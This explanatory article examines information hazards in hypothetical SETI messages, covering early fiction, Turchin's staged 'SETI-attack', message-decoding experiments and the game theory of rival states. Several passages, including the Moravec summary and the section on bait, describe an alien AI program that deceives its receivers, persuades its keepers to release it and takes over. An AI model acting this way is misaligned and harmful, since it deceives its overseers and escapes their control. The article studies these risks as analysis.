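# Information hazards in messages from unknown distant senders: the dangers of receiving and of transmitting

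## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find signs of technology beyond Earth, mostly by listening for artificial radio signals. An extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) is any technological civilisation that did not originate on Earth, or a machine successor of one. SETI in this sense involves only receiving. A much smaller number of people deliberately transmit messages towards other stars, which is called messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) or active SETI.

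Some astronomers, philosophers and researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future) argue that the content of a signal alone could harm the people who receive it. Suppose astronomers record a long message from a distant star. After some years of work, they understand enough of it to find a computer program and a promise that the program will cure diseases and solve the energy problem. Someone runs the program, and it carries out the aims of whoever wrote it, which do not include human survival. The sender transmitted only radio waves, and the receivers supplied the computer and chose to run the program.

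Nobody has ever confirmed a message from an extraterrestrial intelligence, so there is no case to study. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity*, point out that without empirical data people can only extrapolate from what they know of the universe and themselves, and that even the most general extrapolation may keep a human bias. The evidence therefore consists of arguments about what senders might want, physical models of how far and how fast signals and spacecraft can travel, exercises in which people try to decode an invented message, and analogies with computer viruses, parasites and the meeting of human societies. The physical models are the most reliable of these, because the same physics holds for any sender. Analogies can make a scenario easier to understand, but they can't show how often it happens.

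The worry also concerns only signals from which people can extract content. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, told the journalist Keith Cooper, for *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (2026), that the impact of a detection depends a lot on whether the signal is a plain tone or carries information. The "Wow!" signal, which the Big Ear telescope in Ohio picked up, contained no detectable information.

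### Receiving and sending

A listener might take in harmful content, while a transmitter might reveal humanity's existence and location to someone hostile who would otherwise not have noticed. The timing also differs. In an example from Baum and colleagues, exchanging signals with a planet 50 light years away, which is close by galactic standards, takes 100 years, so any reply to a transmission, friendly or not, would reach later generations. A message that arrives at Earth could do harm as soon as somebody understands it, and it may have come from much farther away than any transmission from Earth has yet reached.

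Partly for these reasons, Alexey Turchin concludes in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (2018) that listening is more dangerous than transmitting (METI). He also observes that its risks have received much less attention.

Several things probably explain the imbalance. Identifiable people have transmitted messages, including the Arecibo message of 1974 and the later "Cosmic Calls" from Evpatoria in Crimea, so critics have had specific acts to object to. Some of those critics were famous. Baum and colleagues cite the Nobel-winning astronomer Martin Ryle, who opposed active efforts to communicate because he feared an attack, and the geographer Jared Diamond, who called astronomers preparing to beam out signals naive and even dangerous. Diamond could point to how humans have treated unfamiliar humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, a comparison readers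 can follow without technical knowledge.

Listening looks harmless by comparison because it reveals nothing to anyone. Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student in the SETI group at Berkeley, told io9 in *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* that the group's searches only establish whether a signal is present and don't try to decode it. Seth Shostak, a prominent SETI astronomer, told Turchin that he was aware of the risk from listening but did not consider it serious. Shostak's remark is a judgement about the size of the danger, while the other reasons explain why people noticed METI first and have little bearing on which danger is greater.

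### Information hazards

The general term for this kind of harm, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that could either do harm itself or help someone to do it. Bostrom's 2009 draft has nearly the same wording.

Bostrom deliberately limits his definition to true information, because many of the ways false information does harm are obvious. The message in the example above falls outside this definition because the promise that comes with the program is misleading and the program itself is neither true nor false. Writers on extraterrestrial messages use the term "information hazard" more widely. Baum and colleagues, for instance, apply it to a message that draws people into building a dangerous device that seems benign. In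 this wider sense, an information hazard is a risk that arises because information, true or false, spreads, reaches someone, or enables someone to do harm.

Bostrom distinguishes some thirty kinds of information hazard. Most of them (spoilers for football matches, say) have nothing to do with signals from space. These do:

| Category in Bostrom's typology | Source of the risk | A case involving signals |
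| --- | --- | --- |
| Data hazard | Specific data spread | A message contains the genetic sequence of a pathogen |
| Idea hazard | A general idea spreads, even without the details | Receivers learn that a certain weapon is possible |
| Attention hazard | Someone draws attention to information that is already available | An announcement tells everyone with a dish where to point it |
| Information system hazard | Certain inputs make a computer or network misbehave | Signal data exploit a flaw in the software that processes them |
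| Artificial intelligence hazard | A program is clever enough to be a threat whatever equipment it starts with | A program persuades its keepers to release it |
| Development hazard | New knowledge brings new capabilities, with bad consequences | Humans turn an honest gift of technology on one another |
| Enemy hazard | An enemy or potential enemy grows stronger by learning something | A transmission from Earth describes human biology |

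Enemy hazard covers METI. The other categories concern reception, and the difference between two of them, information system hazard and artificial intelligence hazard, matters most for what follows. A computer virus gets into a machine without the owner's consent, and its writer has to know a good deal about that machine. A Trojan horse is a program that people install willingly because they want what it seems to offer. Its writer has to know something about those people and make the program intelligible enough for them to run. Much of the early criticism of the worry was aimed at viruses and did not rule out a Trojan horse.

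### From television drama to journal articles

The idea is almost as old as SETI. Frank Drake made the first radio search, Project Ozma, in 1960, and a year later the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, a television series by the astrophysicist Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. In the story, as Cooper retells it, scientists receive a message from the Andromeda galaxy with instructions for building an advanced computer. Once built, the computer gives them instructions for making a living being, a young woman through whom it aims to take over humanity. The plot already includes a message that describes both a machine and a program to run on it. In Turchin's account, the characters are suspicious at first, but their greed for the technology overcomes their suspicion.

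Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) added uncertainty about what the message contains. Lem's scientists decode part of a neutrino signal and use it to make two strange substances, one of which, io9 recounts, can set off an atomic blast at a distant location. Many of the scientists come to believe that the message describes a weapon, but Lem never reveals whether they are right. Receivers in that position could do themselves great harm even if the sender meant none. In Carl Sagan's more hopeful *Contact* (1985), the characters also worry about the plans they receive, but the machine turns out to be a means of transport.

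The roboticist Hans Moravec described the idea in a non-fiction book, *Mind Children* (1988). In Turchin's summary, humans pick up a program from space through SETI, and the program is an artificial intelligence. It offers its new owner attractive opportunities. After deceiving the owner, it makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts, and finally uses the planet's resources to transmit more copies towards other planets. Turchin compares this strategy to that of a virus or a digger wasp, whose larvae feed on prey that the mother has paralysed.

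In Moravec's version, the message is a kind of parasite. Hoyle's story requires a sender with ill intent toward its receivers, while Moravec's scenario requires a sender only to start the chain, and that civilisation may have died out long ago. The astronomer Milan Ćirković later suggested to io9 that such a program might not even have an author, since it could have evolved by itself in an advanced civilisation's computer network. The scenario also rests on a demanding technical premise, which nobody could test in any part in 1988, that one program could be small enough to transmit, capable enough to outwit strangers, and able to build a transmitter from whatever it finds on arrival.

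Richard Carrigan, of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, brought the worry to SETI researchers. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) he compared it to biological contamination from space, which scientists already treated as a remote but real possibility, and he proposed "decontaminating" SETI signals, that is, treating them so that people can study them without risk. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) quotes the central thesis of a second Carrigan paper, from 2006, that a sender can transfer large amounts of information cheaply at the speed of light even with current technology, and that the message can easily be so large that its intent would not be apparent. According to Turchin, Carrigan also pointed out that a signal might contain bait, the part of a message that gives its receivers a reason to run the program or build the device.

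Baum and colleagues then included these ideas in a much wider survey of the possible outcomes of contact, which they sort into beneficial, neutral and harmful. They divide the harmful outcomes by whether the ETI intends the harm. Intentional harm might come from a selfish ETI, which values only its own interests, or from a universalist one, which gives equal weight to whatever it values, wherever it occurs. A universalist ETI might, for example, attack humanity to protect other civilisations from a species that seems intent on expanding rapidly. Unintentional harm could be physical, such as a disease or an invasive species, or could come through information.

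Their discussion of information hazards runs to three paragraphs, a small part of a long paper, and contains four cases:

- a message that damages human technology in the manner of a computer virus;
- a message that leads people to take a seemingly harmless but destructive course, such as building a dangerous device;
- well-meant data about alien biology, which humans then use, on purpose or by accident, to create a disease or another hazard;
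- a demoralising encounter with a far more advanced culture, after which human society declines or collapses.

The first two do not fit well under the heading of unintentional harm, since Baum and colleagues attribute them to a "malicious" broadcaster. The biological case is more distinctive because it needs neither a deceitful sender nor a clever program. All four assume that the sender of a complex message is far more skilled than the people judging it. The reasoning is that humans have had radio for only about a century, so any civilisation they hear from has probably had advanced technology for much longer.

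Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios in their survey, and they warn that the large number of harmful ones does not mean that harm is likely. They still advise some care in detecting and analysing signals, and they suggest that early messages from Earth keep to simple mathematics and omit details of human biology.

Turchin began circulating drafts on the subject in 2008. In one of them, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, he gave two reasons why Hoyle's plot had remained fiction: most scientists did not believe in strong artificial intelligence, and nobody could make a living organism from its genetic code alone. He thought that progress in DNA synthesis was already removing the second obstacle. In his 2018 article, he called the scheme a "SETI-attack", worked it out stage by stage, and also claimed that something like natural selection would make self-copying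 messages the most common kind. He calls the necessary combination of conditions "not very probable", but asks for precautions because the outcome could be human extinction.

In the same year, Hippke and Learned responded to Carrigan's proposal in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018). They argued that no procedure can make a complex message safe with certainty, and that a receiver who will accept no risk has to destroy it. They still recommended reading it, because they judged the risk very small and the possible benefit very large. By 2022, writers on existential risk had connected the worry to models of expansionist or "grabby" civilisations, which spread from their origin at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they occupy. These models gave a more definite picture of the sender. Radio signals travel faster than any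 ship, so such a civilisation could contact younger societies before it reached them.

The subject returned to television with *Pluribus*, a series in which astronomers receive the recipe for a virus and scientists make it. The series prompted Cooper to ask whether SETI is dangerous. Garrett, who is also vice-chair of the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, told him that the concern is legitimate. Cooper nonetheless reports broad agreement among scientists, including Garrett, that SETI is not dangerous and carries only a small risk, which Cooper compares to that of crossing a road carefully. The comparison is weak because people know roughly how often pedestrians die, and an accident at one crossing doesn't kill everyone else.

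## Could an unknown sender get a usable message across?

Every harm beyond the shock of detection depends on strangers being able to decode the message. The sender can't ask the receivers what they know or correct their mistakes, so the message has to include lessons in its own language. Proposals for such lessons go back to 1960, and since then people have tested a few invented messages on one another.

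### From pulses to a computer

Turchin describes a scenario that begins with a beacon, a conspicuous artificial signal that draws astronomers' attention to a weaker one. The weaker signal consists of two kinds of pulse, which the receivers can write down as ones and zeros.

The sender repeats this stream in a loop. Receivers will almost certainly start listening partway through, and they will miss stretches whenever the Earth's rotation takes the source out of view. Once they notice the repetition, they can compare the copies to fill the gaps and correct errors. Turchin suggests that one pass should probably take less than a year.

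The receivers then have to discover that the stream contains pictures. The sender can help by choosing a message length that is the product of two prime numbers. The Arecibo message has 1,679 bits, and 1,679 is 23 × 73, so anyone who tries to lay the bits out as a rectangle has only two widths to test. Figures appear when the rectangle has 23 columns and 73 rows. *SETI in vivo* (2017) points out that the receivers need not try a rectangle, since the same bits would also fit a spiral or a three-dimensional block. Turchin prefers the method of early television, in which one marker ends each line and another ends each frame. That method also works for moving pictures.

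McConnell, a communication systems engineer, argues in *Communicating With Aliens* (2021) that finding the right layout of an image should be easy. There are three unknowns: the number of bits per pixel, the order of those bits, and one dimension of the grid. A planet photographed against a black sky is easy to spot even in the raw stream, and how squashed its disc looks is a clue to the number of bits per pixel. If the sender includes a picture of a nebula that both sides can see, the receivers can compare it with their own photographs and adjust the colours.

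Turchin thinks aliens would use pictures because eyes have evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth. McConnell has a better argument, which doesn't depend on eyes. Astronomy relies heavily on photography, so a civilisation that signals between stars must know how to handle images, even if its members navigate by echolocation.

In Turchin's scheme, the sender then pairs photographs of transistors, capacitors and resistors with symbols, and uses the symbols to draw the circuit of a simple computer. Turchin assumes that anyone with a radio receiver will recognise the parts. This is the weakest step, because the transistors on a modern chip are far too small to see, their packaging doesn't show what they do, and humans built radios from vacuum tubes for decades.

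The sender can avoid the problem because the receivers need only the computer's rules, not its parts. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and its rules can be very short. Turchin estimates that a few tens of transistors or logic elements would be enough to build one. The receivers wouldn't have to build it, since an ordinary computer can simulate it in software and run its programs at high speed. A sender can also teach the rules through arithmetic, without showing any components.

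### Languages built from arithmetic

The mathematician Hans Freudenthal published the first full design in 1960, in his book on Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*. Lincos starts with numbers, which the sender transmits as groups of pulses, and then introduces signs for "greater than", "equals" and "plus" through examples. Freudenthal then uses conversations about mathematics between two imaginary characters, Ha and Hb, to try to convey things that have no formula, such as how people behave towards one another. *SETI in 2022* (2024) reports that Matessa and colleagues have worked on interpreting received messages, with a method that looks for a message's structure, then its characters and symbols, and finally expressions of physics and mathematics.

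Paul Fitzpatrick, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wondered what programs could do in place of Freudenthal's conversations. His CosmicOS (2014) is a complete message in the form of a programming language. Its four symbols are 0, 1, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. The message begins by counting, repeating a short pattern with one more 1 each time.

Fitzpatrick writes a typical statement as (= 20 (+ 5 15)), meaning 20 equals 5 plus 15. In the transmitted form every sign becomes a number, so the statement reads (2 20 (10 5 15)), where 2 stands for a test of equality and 10 for addition. A receiver who sees enough true statements can work out what 2 and 10 do. According to CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, the message goes from mathematics and logic to running programs, and then to small simulations in which characters and objects interact. Fitzpatrick deliberately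 includes no facts about the real universe.

McConnell gives engineering reasons for sending programs in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021). An interstellar link is slow and unreliable, and the receiver can't ask for a lost passage to be resent, so a sensible sender will compress the data and add error-correcting codes. The encoded data look like random numbers to anyone who doesn't know the method, and McConnell thinks guessing the method would be nearly impossible. The sender therefore also has to transmit a program that decodes the data, in a language the receivers have already learned.

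Such a language needs few elements: brackets or something similar, arithmetic, comparisons, a way to choose between two instructions, a way to store and fetch values, and a way to define reusable functions. McConnell would teach each one with puzzles. From "1 ? 1 = 2", "1 ? 2 = 3" and "4 ? 0 = 4", a reader can tell that "?" means addition. In another of his examples, compression shrinks a photograph of the Earth from 216 megabits to 3.2, with some loss of detail. He concludes that a transmission containing no programs would be surprising.

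If he is right, receivers could infer little about a sender's intentions from executable code in a message, because an honest sender would include it too. The receivers would have to run some of the code just to see the pictures.

### How much could a sender transmit?

According to *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011), the Arecibo message went out at 10 bits a second and took just under three minutes. Turchin assumes 100 bits a second, which would deliver about 3.2 gigabits, or 0.4 gigabytes, in a year. (Turchin gives around 1 gigabit, which is too low by a factor of three.) At Turchin's rate, McConnell's photograph would take 25 days uncompressed and about nine hours compressed. A program McConnell describes for simulating the orbits of 1,000 bodies in the sender's planetary system would take just over two hours.

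A large modern AI system would take much longer to send. In October 2026 Mistral AI gave the size of its model Mistral Large 4 as 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. At 8 bits each, they come to 8.4 trillion bits, which would take about 2,700 years to send once at 100 bits a second.

This result depends on the assumed rate. A sender transmitting at about 270 kilobits a second would need only a year to send the same model. The achievable rate depends on the transmitter's power, the size of the antennas at both ends and the distance, and nobody knows any of these for an unknown sender.

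Turchin's scenario involves a "seed AI", a small program able to learn and improve itself while keeping its original goal, so it doesn't require a finished model. He takes his figure for the size of a mind from Carrigan, who estimated a human mind at around 1 gigabyte. Sending that much data would take two and a half years at 100 bits a second, or a year at about 250.

The human genome seems to support a figure of this size. It has about three billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so each counts as 2 bits. The total is roughly 6 gigabits, or two years of transmission. The argument is that the genome contains the inherited instructions for growing a brain, so the design of a general learner can't be longer than that.

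The argument's weakness is that a genome does nothing by itself. It works only inside a living cell, which already has the machinery to read it, and the resulting brain learns very little without years of sights, sounds and teaching. The 6 gigabits include neither the cell nor this experience. A sender could make up for the missing cell by describing a universal computer, but the receivers would have to give the program data about their world and enough computing power to learn from it. Today's language models are similar in that the code that trains one is tiny compared with its parameters, but the training takes an enormous amount of text. A short program might therefore be enough, provided the receivers cooperate for long enough to teach it.

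### Trying it out on people

Frank Drake ran the earliest known test in 1962. Heller (2017), in *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*, recounts that Drake sent an early version of the Arecibo message to the nine other people who had attended a SETI conference the year before. Only Bernard Oliver replied, with a string of bits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass, so he had evidently recognised the format. About a year later, an electronics engineer decoded the message after seeing it in a magazine for amateur code-breakers. However, Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* says that none of Drake's colleagues succeeded.

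A message without pictures also turned out to be readable. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a test in which Michael Busch wrote a message of about 75 kilobits for Rachel Reddick, a physicist, to decipher. To imitate a real detection, Busch removed the first 10 to 20 per cent of the message and about 2 per cent of the rest. Reddick worked mostly with pencil and paper. She first noticed two strings that occurred very often and in almost equal numbers, and identified them as brackets. She then worked out equality, whole numbers and arithmetic.

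To get from numbers to physical things, Busch then used pure numbers that are the same in any system of units, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,836. From these he defined units of measurement, then particles, atoms and simple molecules, and finally the Sun and its planets, including one with oxygen in its air. Reddick decoded all of it correctly in about twelve hours and found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Busch had helped her only by warning her that the message didn't use the picture format of earlier transmissions. Five undergraduates also tried, each for an hour at most. Three found the brackets, and two of those got as far as whole numbers.

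René Heller, an astrophysicist at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, tested a much larger audience with his SETI Decrypt Challenge. On 26 April 2016 he posted 1,902,341 bits on Twitter and Facebook. The number is 7 × 359 × 757, and the bits form seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The opening pages contain a frame, a count from 0 to 756 and a list of prime numbers. The next four pictures show a wave, an alien, its transmitter and its home, each with a length and a time written above it as numbers. To find the unit of length, solvers had to match the number above the wave to the signal's supposed wavelength. They could then work out the alien's height, 2.45 metres.

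The first solutions arrived the next day. By the deadline on 3 June, Heller had received 305 replies, including questions and insults, and 66 of them, from 71 people, were correct. He estimates that about half of the correct solutions were fully independent. That is hard to check because few entries were correct before 7 May, when Heller published three hints, including the factors of the message length, and someone posted a spoiler on Reddit. Most later entries were correct. In his call, Heller had also told everyone that the pulses were binary digits and asked for the alien's height and lifetime, so solvers knew what the numbers might mean.

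All three of these messages were meant to be easy to understand. The media artist Daniela de Paulis instead wanted the message in her project A Sign in Space to allow several interpretations and to challenge human-centred thinking, the Green Bank Observatory reports. In May 2023 the European Space Agency's Trace Gas Orbiter sent this invented alien message to Earth from orbit around Mars. De Paulis told the SETI League that composing it had taken two years and that only she and two collaborators knew the content.

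According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), an online community of 5,000 people took only ten days to extract the message from the raw radio data. They reduced a 4.8-gigabyte recording to an 8.2-kilobyte image of five clusters of white dots on black. They had some advantages over astronomers receiving a real alien signal, since they knew when the signal would arrive and could compare it with the orbiter's earlier transmissions.

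Decoding the image took more than a year. People suggested star maps, Morse code and a system for counting from one to five. On 7 June 2024 two Americans, Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli, sent de Paulis the answer. They told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that they had spent thousands of hours on it. In an account published by the SETI Institute, Ken Chaffin explains that he treated the dots as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed local rule. He found instructions for the rule in the message's header. After 6,625 steps the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids for a single frame.

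KTVZ reported that the designers had confirmed the solution, but that the community had not agreed on what the amino acids were meant to convey. ESA asked readers whether the message might be a peaceful greeting or "a recipe for destruction", and nothing in the diagrams showed which it was.

Heller's message was nearly thirty times as long as de Paulis's, but people solved it within a day. Length evidently matters less than how hard the sender tries to be understood, and a sender who wants strangers to run a program has every reason to try hard. The Chaffins' solution came closest of any of these exercises to the dangerous case, because they had to find a rule in an unknown message and run it on a computer before they could see what it produced.

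None of these exercises could test a reader from another world. Heller concedes that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth, because no two human civilisations with modern astronomy have developed independently. Reddick had studied the same physics as Busch. The Chaffins recognised amino acids because the diagrams followed human conventions. DePaulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* quotes Ken Chaffin on the single and double lines that stood for chemical bonds. Every participant also knew that a solution existed. The results show that people can teach other people a language through bits alone, but the success rate for aliens could be anywhere below the rate for humans.

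### Can meaning travel without a conversation?

Critics of the idea doubt that better design would help. Heller calls the difficulty the incommensurability problem, a term he takes from Douglas Vakoch, who now heads METI International. A sender doesn't know whether the receivers use symbols at all, let alone what they would take a given symbol to mean. Children learn words from people who point at things and correct mistakes, and neither is possible across light years. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) describes the interpretation of any message as highly dependent on the observer.

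Research on animals gives the objection some support. McConnell describes how the biologist Con Slobodchikoff worked out that prairie dogs have distinct calls for humans, coyotes and dogs. His team could do this because they watched which predator was approaching when each call came. Whales and dolphins are harder to observe, and although statistics suggest that their calls form a sophisticated system, nobody has matched the calls to specific meanings. People who received a radio message from a distant star would be unable to observe the sender's behaviour at all.

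The usual reply is that sender and receiver do have objects in common. Busch and Reddick assume only the mathematics, physics and astronomy needed to build a radio telescope. The mass of a proton is the same everywhere, and both sides can look at the same stars. McConnell adds that a sender could design every part of a message to teach humans its language, which whales aren't trying to do.

He still expects the reply to work better for some subjects than for others. A sender can link a number to a picture of a planet but can't draw sweetness, fear or boredom. A receiver might learn how such words relate to one another without learning what they refer to. Reddick's experience fits both sides of the dispute. She struggled where the message left pure mathematics, as the critics would predict, but she got through because she knew the same constants as the sender.

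A harmful program would probably be easier to get across than a bait such as a promised cure for disease. Programs consist of arithmetic and logic, which strangers are most likely to share, whereas a bait requires the receivers to understand an offer and believe a motive. Receivers can also run a program without understanding what it is for. In CosmicOS's *Sending the lambda calculus into deep space*, Fitzpatrick explains that he designed his code so that readers can treat it as a black box and learn from what it does. Receivers who failed to translate a single sentence might still run the program, hoping that its output would explain the rest of the message.

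## What harm could a message do once it is understood?

A message can do harm only through what its receivers do with it, so we can sort the harms by how much the receivers have to do. Some messages could do harm if people merely believed them, while others would teach something dangerous that people would have to use. In what Turchin calls a SETI attack, people have to build a device or run a program.

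### Believing a message

Hippke and Learned give the example of a threat to make the Sun go supernova the next day, which could cause widespread panic whether or not it was true. They think a longer, demoralising text is more realistic, and mention a debate over whether the Bible destroyed the Roman Empire. Baum and colleagues think even a friendly civilisation could have this effect, because stone-age societies have usually collapsed after meeting modern ones. An essay in Nautilus adds that people are so social that new information could spread before they notice its effect.

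The least convincing part of the argument is that reading a message could make a society collapse. Stone-age societies contacted by outsiders also faced diseases, weapons and settlers, none of which a radio signal can carry. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) cites a report from NASA-sponsored workshops in the early 1990s that warned against such comparisons, noting that many meetings between human societies had benefited both sides and that no historical event closely matches the detection of an alien signal. The threatened supernova is also physically impossible, because the Sun has far too little mass to explode in that way. A demoralising text would need words for feelings and beliefs, which are the hardest to teach to strangers.

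People could also panic over something the sender never said. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, expects invented decodings and deliberate misinformation to spread faster than careful analysis after any confirmed detection. AI systems could add to the confusion, because a model trained only on human languages and images may produce a fluent reading that reflects its training more than the signal. This harm seems more likely than a successful threat from space because nobody has to understand the message for it to happen. It is also less likely to be fatal, since societies have survived many false rumours.

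### Using what a message teaches

A friendly civilisation could do harm by accident, according to a reader's comment on *Malware from Space* (2018), security expert Schneier's blog post about Hippke and Learned's paper. The civilisation might send a mathematics lesson that includes fast ways to find the prime factors of a huge number and to compute discrete logarithms. Much of the encryption that protects payments and private messages relies on these problems being very hard to solve, so anyone who understood the lesson could break that encryption.

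Cryptographers have since prepared for part of this danger, because a large quantum computer would also solve both problems. The American standards agency NIST published its first replacement methods in 2024, but installing them everywhere takes years, and alien mathematics might break them too. The main weakness of this example is that nobody knows whether a fast solution for ordinary computers exists. If one does, receivers could use it immediately on machines they already own.

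Physical technology would be much harder for receivers to use. Wright and colleagues compare them to medieval scholars with a translated textbook on nuclear weapons design, who would lack both the physics to understand it and the industry to use it. On this view, a hint helps only people already close to a discovery. Wright and colleagues allow for exceptions such as fusion and advanced AI, where humans may know enough to benefit. They add that no country would keep its lead for long, because others would be almost as close to the same discovery. One country would therefore be less likely to dominate the rest, but many would soon have a dangerous technology.

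Turchin imagines a trap in which the senders recommend quickly compressing ten kilograms of plutonium as a new source of energy, and doing so causes a disaster for the whole planet. Physicists would distrust this recipe, since the Nagasaki bomb worked by compressing plutonium. The trap would work as Turchin describes only if humans could trigger some unknown physical effect with equipment they already have.

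A distant sender would have trouble writing a recipe for a virus that infects people, as in *Pluribus*. Cooper points out that such viruses are closely adapted to human biology, which the sender has never seen. Honest instructions could also do harm, because people might decode them incorrectly and act on the mistake, as Garrett warns.

### From the beacon to the program

The comparison with medieval scholars is much weaker if the message contains a working program. Readers of a textbook must do all the work themselves, but a program that can learn might supply the skills they lack. Garrett lists running instructions that nobody understands as a risk of an information-rich signal, though he considers it more speculative than human error. The least supported part of this argument is how much the program could do after someone started it.

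Turchin presents his attack as one of several possible scenarios. He borrows a rule from computer security that a single hole makes a system vulnerable, so proving it safe means closing every hole. A mistake in his scenario would therefore not prove that listening is safe. But the rule doesn't make the scenario more likely, because every stage up to the takeover has to succeed before anyone is harmed.

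The stages up to the program itself depend on the following conditions:

| Stage | What must be true | How contestable it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beacon: a conspicuous object attracts astronomers | A hostile sender exists within view, and astronomers investigate strange objects | Nobody knows whether such a sender exists. Astronomers do investigate: they checked the star KIC 8462852 for radio signals after it dimmed strangely |
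| Data channel: a weaker signal nearby repeats a long message | Receivers can collect the whole message | The engineering is sound for nearby stars, but a distant sender needs far more power |
| Language lesson: pictures and symbols teach receivers to read | Both sides share enough mathematics and physics | Humans have managed this only with other humans |
| Computer description: the message defines a simple machine | Receivers recognise the rules of computation | There is little to dispute, because the rules can be very short and existing computers can imitate the machine |
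| Program: the message contains a seed AI | A general learner fits into the message and keeps its goal as it improves itself | This is highly contestable, since nobody has written such a program |

Garrett's description of a real detection fits the beacon and data channel fairly well. A steady tone could accompany a weaker signal that only later observations reveal. Astronomers might therefore publish the position of what seemed a simple beacon, then discover that it carried a message. By then, anyone with suitable equipment could record the message.

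The program is the most doubtful item in the table. In *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, an earlier draft of his article, Turchin cites a neural-network specialist's estimate that 10,000 lines of code would be enough, which is 100 kilobytes by Turchin's rule of ten bytes a line. He also calls 1 gigabyte a more probable size. This ten-thousandfold difference shows how little anyone knows about the smallest possible seed AI.

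Turchin argues that the program would only need to beat humans in "several games" and know more than they do about astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory. It wouldn't need to be conscious or creative. He points out that computers already beat people at chess. But chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, while a program arriving on Earth would have to deal with people it knew nothing about.

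### Four kinds of bait

The receivers now have a program and a machine to run it on, but they still need a reason to start it. Turchin suggests four offers a dishonest sender might make.

One possible bait is an offer of humanitarian aid, such as a promise to cure diseases and solve the energy problem. The sender openly says that the message contains an AI program but lies about the program's goal. The offer also explains why people must run the program. A distant sender can't know human biology well enough to send a finished cure, so even an honest one might have to send a program that could study the problem on Earth.

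A second bait is the promise of dominance over the other recipients, which starts a race to build the computer and makes safety measures look like a waste of time. For this to work, the sender has to guess that its receivers live in competing groups and convey the idea of an advantage.

The sender could also invent a shared enemy, warning that another civilisation threatens humanity and inviting people to join a "Galactic Alliance". Joining would involve building an installation from the sender's blueprints. People might have no way to check the warning except through more messages from the same source.

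The remaining bait is access to a galactic network. The sender claims that people need a more powerful receiver, which includes computers, to reach vast databases. Astronomers might find this offer the easiest to accept because it resembles their normal work. Hippke and Learned's sample message combines the offer with reassurance: "We are friends. The galactic library is attached."

Turchin accepts that any of these offers could be genuine. He also describes a less direct approach, in which people believe they have overheard a message between two other civilisations. They might then be less suspicious, because a message meant for someone else would not seem like a trap.

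Bait to get people to run the program is harder to convey than the program itself, but Turchin doesn't think the attack depends on bait. He expects that if tens of thousands of people had the message, somebody would run the program out of curiosity.

One objection is that people would recognise such crude bait. The plot has been familiar since *A for Andromeda*, and the first reader to comment on Schneier's post recalled a novel in which aliens send instructions for a malicious AI. Turchin agrees that most people would understand the danger.

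A sender could make a harmful message harder to recognize by giving something useful first. In the film *Species* (1995), as Cooper recounts, aliens send instructions for making limitless fuel, and also alien DNA with directions for combining it with human DNA. People who had tested the fuel would have real evidence that the sender could be trusted. Distrusting all programs wouldn't help much either, because an honest sender has good reasons to include them. Turchin's main answer, though, is that most people's caution doesn't matter if one person is willing to take the risk.

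### Why one refusal is not enough

Arithmetic supports Turchin's answer. If *n* groups have the message and each independently has a probability *p* of running the program, the probability that at least one runs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is only 1 per cent, this probability is 63 per cent for 100 groups and over 99 per cent for 500.

Real groups would not decide independently, so a convincing public warning might deter nearly all of them at once. Far fewer groups could run the program if it needed an expensive computing centre. But once many groups have the message and can run it, a large majority in favour of caution offers little protection.

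Rivalry can push even a cautious government towards running the program. In Turchin's example, the world learns that country A has received a message from the Andromeda galaxy. Other countries hurry to build radio telescopes because they fear missing a strategic advantage. If the message offers unlimited power, they can't know whether A will accept, even if A promises to refuse and pleads with them to do the same.

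A numerical example shows the effect of this distrust. Suppose country B thinks the program has a 50 per cent chance of being a trap that would destroy everyone and a 50 per cent chance of being a genuine source of power. B also believes that A is 90 per cent likely to run it. If B refuses, it faces a 45 per cent chance of destruction and a 45 per cent chance that A will dominate it. If B runs the program too, the chance of destruction rises only to 50 per cent, and A can no longer dominate B. A frightened government might well choose to run it.

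If B believes A is only 10 per cent likely to run the program, the same calculation favours refusing. Refusing leaves a 5 per cent chance of destruction and a 5 per cent chance of domination, while running the program raises the chance of destruction to 50 per cent. B's opinion of the message is the same in both cases, so the result changes only because B trusts A more.

Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued in 2020 that even a passive detection could set off a struggle between states for control of the information. In Centauri Dreams' *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020), Wisian compares this struggle to the theft of nuclear secrets in the 1940s and 1950s and to Byzantine espionage to learn how China made silk. Both cases show that states will steal valuable knowledge, but the thieves knew that the technology worked, and nobody could be sure that an alien program would.

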